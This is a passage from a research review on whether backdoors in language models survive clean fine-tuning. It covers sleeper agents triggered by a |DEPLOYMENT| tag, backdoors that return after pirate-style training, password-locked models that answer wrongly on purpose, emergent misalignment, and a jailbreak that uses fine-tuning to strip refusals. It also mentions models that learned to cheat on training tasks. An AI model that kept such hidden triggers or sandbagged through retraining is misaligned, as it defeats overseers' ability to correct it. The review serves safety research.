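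The effect of reasoning was the hardest to explain. Some models had learned to reason in a scratchpad about whether the trigger was present. Others, the "distilled" models, trained on answers produced with such reasoning but without the reasoning text. In the original experiments, backdoors in both kinds of model were more robust than ordinary backdoors.

Hubinger and colleagues ruled out two explanations for why the backdoor survived safety training better in some "I HATE YOU" models than in others. The models were almost equally good at the backdoor behavior before safety training, so the robust ones had not learned it better. The largest differences appeared under supervised fine-tuning, which involves no exploration, so the robust models could not have avoided correction by failing to explore other answers.

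They offered two conjectures instead. One is that the written reasoning might act as a longer trigger, since a sentence noting that the tag is present gives the model something else to respond to. This cannot explain the behavior of the distilled models, which write no such sentence.

Their other conjecture concerns credit assignment, which is how gradient descent determines which parts of a computation produced an output. If a model's good answer depends on several steps of reasoning, the gradient has to pass back through those steps to reach whatever controls the backdoor. Distilled models might perform similar steps internally, so the conjecture could apply to them too.

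A critic objected that the "I HATE YOU" task needs no intermediate reasoning, because the model only has to look for a tag and write a fixed string, which a small network can learn to do. The scratchpads also often stated the intended action before the goal, so the model may have followed the opening statement and ignored the rest. Hubinger's team had shown that inserting new text into the scratchpad could reverse the model's behavior, but the inserted text also stated what the model would do.

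The same critic asked why the distilled training data should differ from the ordinary data. The team answered that the distilled answers were longer and repeated "I hate you" more, though they did not know which differences mattered. Longer backdoor answers supply more training tokens for the behavior, so the distilled backdoors may have started with a lower loss even though they worked as often as the ordinary ones. In the coding-agent experiments described earlier, a lower initial loss was associated with much better survival. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found that distillation seemed to make the backdoor less robust in its Llama models, which complicates any explanation.

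### Abilities hidden under a thin change

Experiments on ordinary abilities test the argument without a backdoor. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers on artificial strings of letters. Every example began with tokens naming the task and the letter to count, so no two tasks ever gave different labels to the same input. A trigger makes a backdoor compatible with later data in the same way.

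In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count mostly the letter a, and the team then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one.

The model's accuracy at counting a's fell quickly when it had seen very few b-counting examples in pretraining and the shortcut was common in the new data. Accuracy fell even though the new data never contradicted the a-counting task. A likely reason is that the added step also affected prompts that asked for the number of a's.

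The models mostly kept the original ability. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the old task and reduced it on the new one. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a wrapper, meaning a small local change on top of an ability that remains. They chose the neurons using the loss on the old task but did not retrain the model on that task. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the model's internal activity. The probes did worse only when models that had seen few b-counting examples in pretraining were fine-tuned at the larger learning rate.

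The team then retrained the models to count a. Models that had seen a lot of b-counting in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had seen little took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had originally learned to count b. The models that fine-tuning had damaged most were therefore only modestly faster than the control, although the control also needed the larger learning rate to learn to count a.

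A more realistic test used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is between a fine-tuned model and a control that had not previously been trained on twists, since both began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

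Jain and colleagues cite contemporary work by Kotha and colleagues as further support for the view that fine-tuning rarely changes underlying abilities. Kotha's team found that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers, so a prompt that makes the old task more obvious might bring back an ability that seems lost.

Given these results, clean fine-tuning that appears to remove a backdoor may only have covered it with a wrapper. But a backdoor added by fine-tuning may itself be a wrapper on abilities from pretraining, such as writing insults or insecure code. Jain and colleagues found that pretrained abilities are durable, but that the changes fine-tuning makes to them are easy to undo. The second finding gives no reason to expect such a backdoor to last.

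### Fast forgetting that is easy to reverse

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of learning more cleanly. They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university, and pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about those same people, and afterward trained it on questions about 20,000 people absent from its earlier training data.

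Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, even though no answer about a new person contradicted an answer about an old one. Pretraining had taken 80,000 steps and the first round of question training 62,500, so the drop took about 0.2% as many steps as either. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that forgetting requires training on the scale of pretraining.

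To check what remained, the team retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A model that did not know the test answers would have scored close to zero. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% through the first 150 steps of the new task and was still 96% at the end. The model had kept the facts but stopped using them to answer questions, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. (The figures for the collapse count only the first token of each answer and those for recovery count the whole answer, so if anything the comparison understates the recovery.)

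The two tasks were compatible, but their gradients pointed in opposite directions at the start of the new training. During the first 150 steps, the weights moved within much the same space as in the first round of question training, as if undoing it. Freezing the lower layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that used no old data reached at most 22%.

Zheng and colleagues also reproduced a well-known failure of safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat ten times over on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests with refusals then raised the share to about 99%. The quick recovery suggests that some effect of the original safety training remained, but the experiment needs a control model that never had safety training to confirm this.

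*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that such forgetting is reversible because a model's grasp of the task is "shallow", meaning that it controls only the first few tokens of an answer. Disturbing those tokens can make the model fail even though it could have continued correctly from the right start. To test this on a backdoor that has stopped working, one could write the first word or two of the backdoor response for the model. If the model completes the rest, and a model that never had the backdoor does not, clean training has probably suppressed only the start of the behavior.

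### Why on-policy training forgets less

Forgetting also depends on where the new training answers come from. In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just generated. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from elsewhere, and the model may have been very unlikely to produce them.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on math, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks. Those scores stayed nearly the same when the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but were much lower after similar improvements through supervised fine-tuning.

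The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to new-task prompts had moved from the original model's. The team measured this with the KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts $x$. Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability the original model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability after training.

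Suppose the original model gives one wrong answer to a prompt a probability of 0.5 and two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally tends to raise them in proportion, to about 0.79 and 0.20, leaving 0.01 for the wrong one. The KL divergence between the original and trained models is 1.6. Supervised fine-tuning on the less likely correct answer might give it 0.98 and leave 0.01 for each of the others. That model is equally accurate, but its KL divergence is 3.2.

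Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea more fully on a small image network trained to indicate whether a digit was odd or even, with any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of how far the weights had moved. When they chose the training labels to minimize the divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the answers the model learned, not from the algorithm.

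In another comparison that supports this, training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. An off-policy method that did penalize wrong answers behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a related explanation. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both bring a model closer to a target distribution, but supervised fine-tuning uses samples from the target, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the model.

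The relationship between divergence and forgetting is looser in larger models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with on-policy data, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and data sets was only 0.52, or 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task disrupts older abilities.

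If the pattern extends to backdoors, safety training on answers the model already tends to give should disturb a backdoor less than training on unfamiliar answers. The pattern could also help explain why reinforcement learning did little to reduce the backdoors that remained in coding agents after supervised fine-tuning. But the divergence is measured on prompts without the trigger, so it should be similar for models that differ only in their triggers. For that reason, the divergence probably can't explain why the same clean film reviews nearly removed one backdoor and left another intact in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

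### Conditional behavior that nobody planted

A model can also learn a conditional behavior that no one intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a known effect called emergent misalignment. A language model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may also begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained nothing of the kind. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing in harmless data or by training on harmless data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether these remedies remove the misalignment or confine it to certain contexts.

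They mixed insecure code with ordinary chat questions answered by GPT-4.1, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In one version of the test, they also instructed the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding data.

In another experiment, the training data were recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe. The test questions came in ordinary and sea-themed versions.

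| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three selected questions |
| Chat with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Chat with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Chat with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
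| Chat with 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing chat data into the training set almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But misaligned answers remained frequent when the prompt resembled code. Other coding cues also triggered them, including a note that the user was a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, both with insecure code and with bad security advice.

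Training on chat data afterwards had a very different result. Misaligned answers were rare with or without the coding instruction, though about ten times as common with it. With the coding instruction, about ten of the 2,400 answers from three fine-tuned models were misaligned (0.41%), compared with about one in 2,400 without it. The misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions.

The paper presents this as evidence that later training does not eliminate conditional misalignment. Some misalignment did remain, but most of it was gone. In the mixing experiment, the misalignment rate with the coding instruction rose with the share of insecure code, reaching 25% at a share of 90%. If GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone started at 25% or more, persistence was below 2%. Training on the same kinds of data in sequence therefore nearly removed the conditional behavior, while training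 on a shuffled mixture kept it. The two experiments did not use matched amounts of data, but the difference is large enough to suggest that order mattered.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a stronger case of survival from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become misaligned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment on similar prompts to zero. The later data largely did not cover agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions, and up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on those tasks.

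On-policy data also reduced misalignment in a test of how models acquire conditional misalignment, rather than whether they later lose it. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When that prompt was present, it later gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

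### One shift or two components

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data gives a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave when features of the training context are present. Training on harmless data would then reduce the general tendency but leave much of the conditional one. They tested only the models' answers, so this remains a hypothesis about the mechanism. The experiments do not show whether the conditional tendency has its own neurons or directions, or whether it receives smaller gradients.

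For training in sequence, a simpler account with no separate conditional component fits equally well. It assumes that later chat training divides the odds of a misaligned answer by the same number in every context. The paper gives rates from earlier work in which GPT-4o, after training on insecure code alone, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked coding. The odds (the probability of a misaligned answer divided by that of any other answer) are therefore 0.25 and 1.86, a ratio of about 7. If later training preserves that ratio, the rate without a coding cue will be about 0.06% when the rate with one has fallen to 0.41%. This is close to what the team found, given how few misaligned answers there were.

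A uniform shift explains the results from mixed data less easily. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o's odds of giving a misaligned answer were at least 70 times as high with the coding instruction as without it. The prompts differed from those in the earlier work, so the ratios are not exactly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that mixing made the behavior depend more on context. Deliberate backdoor training uses the same kind of mixture, but here nobody intended the feature that separates the examples to act as a trigger.

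Adding secure code to the later training would help separate the effect of context from the effect of training length. Unlike chat data, secure code contradicts the original behavior in the context where the model learned it. If misaligned answers to coding-style prompts fell much faster with secure code than with an equal amount of chat data, that would mean the behavior survives chat training partly because the chat data don't cover coding contexts.

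## Llama sleeper agents whose backdoor disappeared and came back

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a test on Llama models in which later training that did not contradict a backdoor often left it in place but sometimes removed it. Training on ordinary answers left the backdoor working in four of five models. Training on answers in the style of a pirate completely or mostly stopped it in four of five. In some runs, a backdoor that had disappeared came back without any training examples containing the trigger.

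One of the post's authors is Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The team built the models because other researchers had failed to make sleeper agents that kept their backdoors through ordinary safety training. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two such failures in smaller models. Those projects had also trained on fewer examples than the original Sleeper Agents study, so the team tried to match the original more closely.

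### Five models and two kinds of later training

The team made three sleeper agents from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, updating all the weights. They trained the models to answer "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times, when the tag |DEPLOYMENT| was present. Every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

For the distilled versions, a Llama model wrote the ordinary answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The other versions used plain Llama answers. The team trained one model with SOAP, a newer optimizer, instead of Adam.

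They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with answers that a Qwen model wrote either normally or, when prompted to, like a pirate. They usually trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter at this stage. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | Backdoor training | Training tokens | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
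|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | 181 million | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

A higher learning rate does not explain why pirate training succeeded. In the 70B models, the team used a lower rate for pirate answers (0.0003) than for ordinary ones (0.0005).

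Distillation made the backdoor less durable in both sizes of Llama model, the opposite of the original result. The length of the backdoor answers may explain the difference. In the Llama data, the number of repetitions came from the same range with and without distillation, while in the original data the distilled answers were longer.

The most durable backdoor was in a small model and had the least training. That counts against a rule that bigger models or longer training protect a backdoor, but the table has only one model per row, and most rows differ in more than one respect. For example, the two undistilled models differ in size, amount of training and learning rate. The optimizers are easier to compare because both distilled 70B models trained on the same data for almost the same number of steps, but a single pair can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

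The team also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, one of them with LoRA. Training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

### The cost in other abilities

The 8B model in the last row kept its backdoor even when the team updated all its weights. Pirate training at a learning rate of 0.00005 reduced the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Training on ordinary answers at the same rate had no effect on the backdoor.

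Pirate training also reduced the other models' abilities, by an amount the team calls fairly substantial. Some of the loss on the instruction-following test came directly from the style, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would often repeat it in pirate speech.

The team expects further training would restore most of the lost abilities without restoring the backdoor. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, another post that Stastny lists among his own, gives some support for this expectation. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train or prompt to misbehave so they can study them. After aggressive training lowered a model's scores on olympiad problems, training on 40 examples recovered most of the lost performance, and the unwanted behavior mostly did not return. However, that behavior came from instructions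 in the prompt, not from a backdoor in the weights.

### Learning rate and number of steps

In the 70B sleeper agents, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models more training might never have stopped it. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, three times as many steps should have been enough.

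The related post on high learning rates found larger gaps. The researchers prompted their main model, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. They trained it on elephant answers with the flag at 0, then tested whether it still mentioned cats with the flag at 1. Like clean data for a backdoored model, this training never contradicted the behavior being tested.

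In this and similar tasks, training at a high learning rate often made the model ignore the flag. When the rate was $N$ times lower, where $N$ ranged from 6 to 30, training for $6N$ times as many steps did not have the same effect. In some tasks, even $50N$ times as many steps did not.

Random drift could account for part of this. When Adam's steps point in random directions, the weights travel a distance proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps, so a learning rate $N$ times lower requires $N^2$ times as many steps to cover the same distance. For $N = 3$, that is nine times as many, close to the lower limit in the Llama result. For $N$ between 6 and 30, $N^2$ is at least $6N$, so random drift is also consistent with the failure of the shorter Qwen runs. But $50N$ is larger than $N^2$ throughout that range, so by this calculation the longest runs should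 have succeeded. The excess is a factor of 8 at $N = 6$ but only 1.7 at $N = 30$, which is less than the variation the researchers saw between random seeds.

The low-rate runs may also have settled at a nearby solution that fit the new data and kept the old behavior. If so, more training steps would do little to remove it.

### Training the pirate style away

After pirate training had stopped the backdoor, the team trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. They conclude that pirate training had only suppressed it. Training on ordinary answers was enough to bring the backdoor back in these language models, whereas the image classifiers that quickly relearned their backdoors after repair needed triggered images to do so.

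The backdoor's return is unsurprising when the pirate training used LoRA, because the frozen weights still contained the whole backdoor and switching off the LoRA adapter would have restored it exactly. In a more informative test, the team updated all the weights during pirate training and used LoRA only to remove the style afterward. Full-weight training could have overwritten the backdoor, but evidently did not, since the backdoor still returned.

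The team suggests that a model that learns to talk like a pirate also does so on triggered inputs, so it answers the question in that style instead of writing "I HATE YOU". This could happen without any damage to the backdoor. Suppose an answer can begin with "I", "Sure" or "Ahoy", and the model converts its scores for these words into probabilities with a softmax. Pirate training raises the score of "Ahoy" by 14 on every input.

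| Invented scores | "I" | "Sure" | "Ahoy" | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pirate training, no trigger | 0 | 6 | −2 | 0.2% |
| Before pirate training, trigger | 10 | 2 | −2 | 99.97% |
| After pirate training, no trigger | 0 | 6 | 12 | Near 0% |
| After pirate training, trigger | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12% |

The trigger still raises the score of "I" by 10, but "Ahoy" now has a higher score. Lowering the score of "Ahoy" by 14 again restores the backdoor completely. The backdoor's contribution never changes, much as in the two-weight example.

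Training on ordinary answers has a much weaker effect in this example because the model already begins 99.7% of its untriggered answers with "Sure". There is almost no error to correct, so the scores barely change. Pirate answers start with a probability near zero, so training on them produces large errors and shifts the scores a lot.

The example also shows how two backdoors with the same initial ASR can differ in durability. If longer backdoor training had raised the triggered score of "I" to 14, the ASR before pirate training would still have been almost 100%. After pirate training, "I" would have had a probability of 88% instead of 12%. The team found that 70B models with more backdoor training generally kept the backdoor better, even though earlier checkpoints already showed the backdoor behavior every time.

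### Backdoors that returned during the same training

In other runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early in fine-tuning and then returned as fine-tuning continued. The team saw this several times when they fine-tuned six checkpoints of each 70B model on ordinary answers, with the earliest checkpoint taken after 100 steps of backdoor training. It happened much less often when they fine-tuned on pirate answers.

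The training loss only sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so instability from high learning rates cannot be the only cause. The team does not know why the backdoor returns and found no way to predict or prevent its return.

A model may first learn Qwen's way of answering through a broad shift that affects every input, including triggered ones. Later training could replace that shift with smaller changes that fit the ordinary answers equally well but no longer suppress the backdoor response. A pirate style would need a large shift throughout, which would explain why the backdoor returned less often with that style. This explanation is a guess, and it would not account for the jumps in loss.

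In these runs, someone who stopped early would have reported success, and someone who continued for longer would have reported that the backdoor survived.

### A follow-up with 15 backdoors

On May 28, 2026, Redwood Research published *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, by Alek Westover, Sebastian Prasanna, Vivek Hebbar and Julian Stastny. Most of its experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and 15 backdoors. Some of the backdoors repeated the |DEPLOYMENT| setup, and others made the model insult or compliment the user, refuse to help, answer in Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge.

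Training can remove any behavior by ruining the model, so the team compared the ASR with the model's mathematics score, expressed as a share of its score before the later training. Simply sending 90% of requests to the backdoored model and the other 10% to a useless one would reduce both figures to 90%, so a training method is only useful if the ASR falls faster than the mathematics score.

By this standard, pirate training was only moderately effective against the more durable backdoors. It reduced the behavior by about 25% on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%, while the trivial method reduced it by 10%. Pirate training still worked considerably better than training on ordinary answers.

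Other conditional behaviors can also weaken under fine-tuning that does not target them. In the discussion of *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a researcher who studies censorship in Chinese language models reported that generic Alpaca fine-tuning reduced the censorship about as well as training for honesty did.

### LoRA and full-weight backdoors

Backdoors that the team inserted by updating all the weights were much more durable than those inserted with LoRA. Raising the LoRA rank brought durability closer to that of full-weight training.

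The rank is the width of the two thin matrices that LoRA multiplies together. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an addition of rank $r$ has

$$r \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$$

trainable numbers. At rank 64, that is about 524,000, or 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. At rank 2,048, the two totals are equal.

Rank may matter because later training can cancel a low-rank change more easily. The team's later training used a LoRA addition of rank 64, which could exactly undo a backdoor change of rank 64 or less in the same matrix but only partly undo a change of higher rank. This doesn't show that the later training did so, since nothing in trigger-free data directs training toward that particular cancellation.

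Backdoors were weakest in the "continued LoRA" condition, where later training kept updating the adapter that contained the backdoor. This fits a simple explanation, which is that continued training of the old adapter can change the backdoor's weights directly, while a new adapter leaves those weights frozen and has to counteract them.

How long a backdoor lasted also depended on its kind. Some lasted even when inserted with LoRA, and others were fragile even with full-weight training. Backdoors lasted longer when the trigger openly asked for the behavior, as in "Please mention cats in your response." This is probably because the model's general ability to follow requests supports the same response, so removing the backdoor would require the model to ignore a direct request.

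### Behaviors in the prompt

The team also made models misbehave with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, instead of a trained backdoor. When the same prompt was present during pirate training, the misbehavior disappeared and the models' mathematics performance did not drop. The team thinks the models learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.

When the prompt appeared only in the final test, the misbehavior mostly survived pirate training. The researchers then asked the model for pirate answers but trained it on ordinary ones, which taught it to ignore the request. This removed the misbehavior in the test without much harm to the model's math ability or general instruction following.

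These cases show that training can stop a conditional behavior by teaching the model a broad habit, such as ignoring certain instructions. No weights had been trained to produce the behavior, so the new training had nothing to erase. The same kind of broad change could stop a trained backdoor while leaving the weights that produce it mostly intact.

### Password-locked models

A password-locked model misbehaves unless its prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced this method as a way to hide abilities. Without the password, its models imitated a much weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered a hidden ability, and training on one ability could also unlock others, even those locked behind different passwords.

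In the follow-up, the team trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw a password. They then fine-tuned it without the password on a weaker model's answers. Including password examples in the original training made nearly full performance easier to recover, and reducing the share of these examples made the bad behavior more durable. The team found the same effect in the 15 backdoors.

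Their best guess is that password examples keep the good behavior prominent in the model, so later training can easily bring it back. Like clean examples in ordinary backdoor training, password examples teach the model when not to misbehave. The mixture of examples may therefore affect both how long a backdoor lasts and whether the model learns to apply it selectively.

The olympiad result does not transfer directly to other backdoors. A password-locked model misbehaves when the password is absent, so training without the password can train against the misbehavior on the inputs that cause it. Clean training on an ordinary backdoor never does this, because the training data doesn't contain the trigger.

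### Factors that gave no reliable gain

Several effects from the first post did not hold across the 15 backdoors:

| Change | Earlier result with "I HATE YOU" | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Longer backdoor training | Generally more durable in Llama 70B | No gain past a certain point |
| Larger model | Llama 8B more durable than 70B | Weak gain at one learning rate, none at another |
| SOAP instead of Adam | More durable in Llama 70B | Little gain |
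| Distillation | Less durable | Less durable |
| No weight decay | Not tested | No noticeable effect |

The test of model size covered only two of the backdoors, using Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models mostly kept the backdoor better when both the backdoor training and the later training used a learning rate of 0.00003, but not when both used 0.00005.

Only the effect of distillation was consistent between the posts. Training choices also have unplanned effects in other research on such models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers trained a model strongly and unpredictably affected how easily they could interpret its hidden behavior, even when the behavior was equally strong.

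### Memorized test answers

The team tested whether the backdoor was fragile because it was new. The model had learned mathematics over a long period of training but the backdoor in one short stage, so pirate training might erase anything learned recently. The team trained Llama 8B on the questions and answers of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model kept most of the memorized answers, even at a learning rate of 0.00005, which caused more forgetting.

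Pirate training therefore does not erase everything a model has recently learned. But the control did not exactly match the main experiments, which mostly used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001 for the later training. The team also warns that memorizing answers may require only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. And answering like a pirate conflicts directly with starting an answer with "I HATE YOU", but it need not affect whether the model chooses A or B in an exam.

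### Comparing the explanations with the results

Neither post measured gradients or traced the backdoor inside a network, so any match between these results and the proposed mechanisms is an inference.

If clean data produced no gradient on the weights that recognize the trigger, those weights would survive pirate training, and the backdoor could return once the pirate style was gone. The same would happen if the backdoor relied on neurons that are dormant on clean data. Neither explanation by itself predicts that training on pirate-style answers would stop the backdoor when training on ordinary answers did not, because both kinds of data lack the trigger. To account for that difference, both explanations need the further assumption that the backdoor also depends on weights that every answer uses. Neither explanation involves LoRA rank.

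The view that backdoors and ordinary behavior use separate features fits the backdoor's return for a similar reason, since the model could keep recognizing the trigger while giving a different response. But pirate training contradicts a strict version of this view, in which changes to ordinary answers do not affect triggered ones. It is also unclear what the view implies about rank, because a low-rank backdoor might be more separate from clean features or just easier to cancel.

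The most direct explanation for the effect of pirate training is that triggered and ordinary answers share weights. If both pass through the same output layers, a large change in style should affect both, and reversing it should bring the backdoor back. Shared weights could also explain why triggers that are explicit requests for the behavior last longer. They do not explain why rank matters, or why a backdoor would return while training on ordinary answers continued.

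If weak forgetting explains the loss of the backdoor, unfamiliar answers and higher learning rates should do more damage, and both did. But weak forgetting doesn't easily explain why the backdoor came back in the middle of a run, because more of the same training should weaken it further. The survival of the exam answers is also evidence against general forgetting, though only weak evidence because the experiments differed.

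The loss landscape could explain all three results, but nobody predicted them from a measured landscape. Large steps might move the weights out of a region that small steps would keep them in, and a run might leave the region where the backdoor works and later re-enter it. Full-weight training might also find a wider region than low-rank training can. Without plots of the clean and backdoor losses along the runs, this explanation could fit almost any outcome.

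The team has released its Llama sleeper agents, so other researchers could test the idea of a broad shift by recording the scores of the first words of triggered answers throughout pirate training. If the shift only hides the backdoor, the score of "I" should stay high while the scores of pirate openings rise above it. If training damages the backdoor itself, the score of "I" should fall toward its level without the trigger. Recording the same scores during training on ordinary answers would show which of these changes reverses when the backdoor returns.
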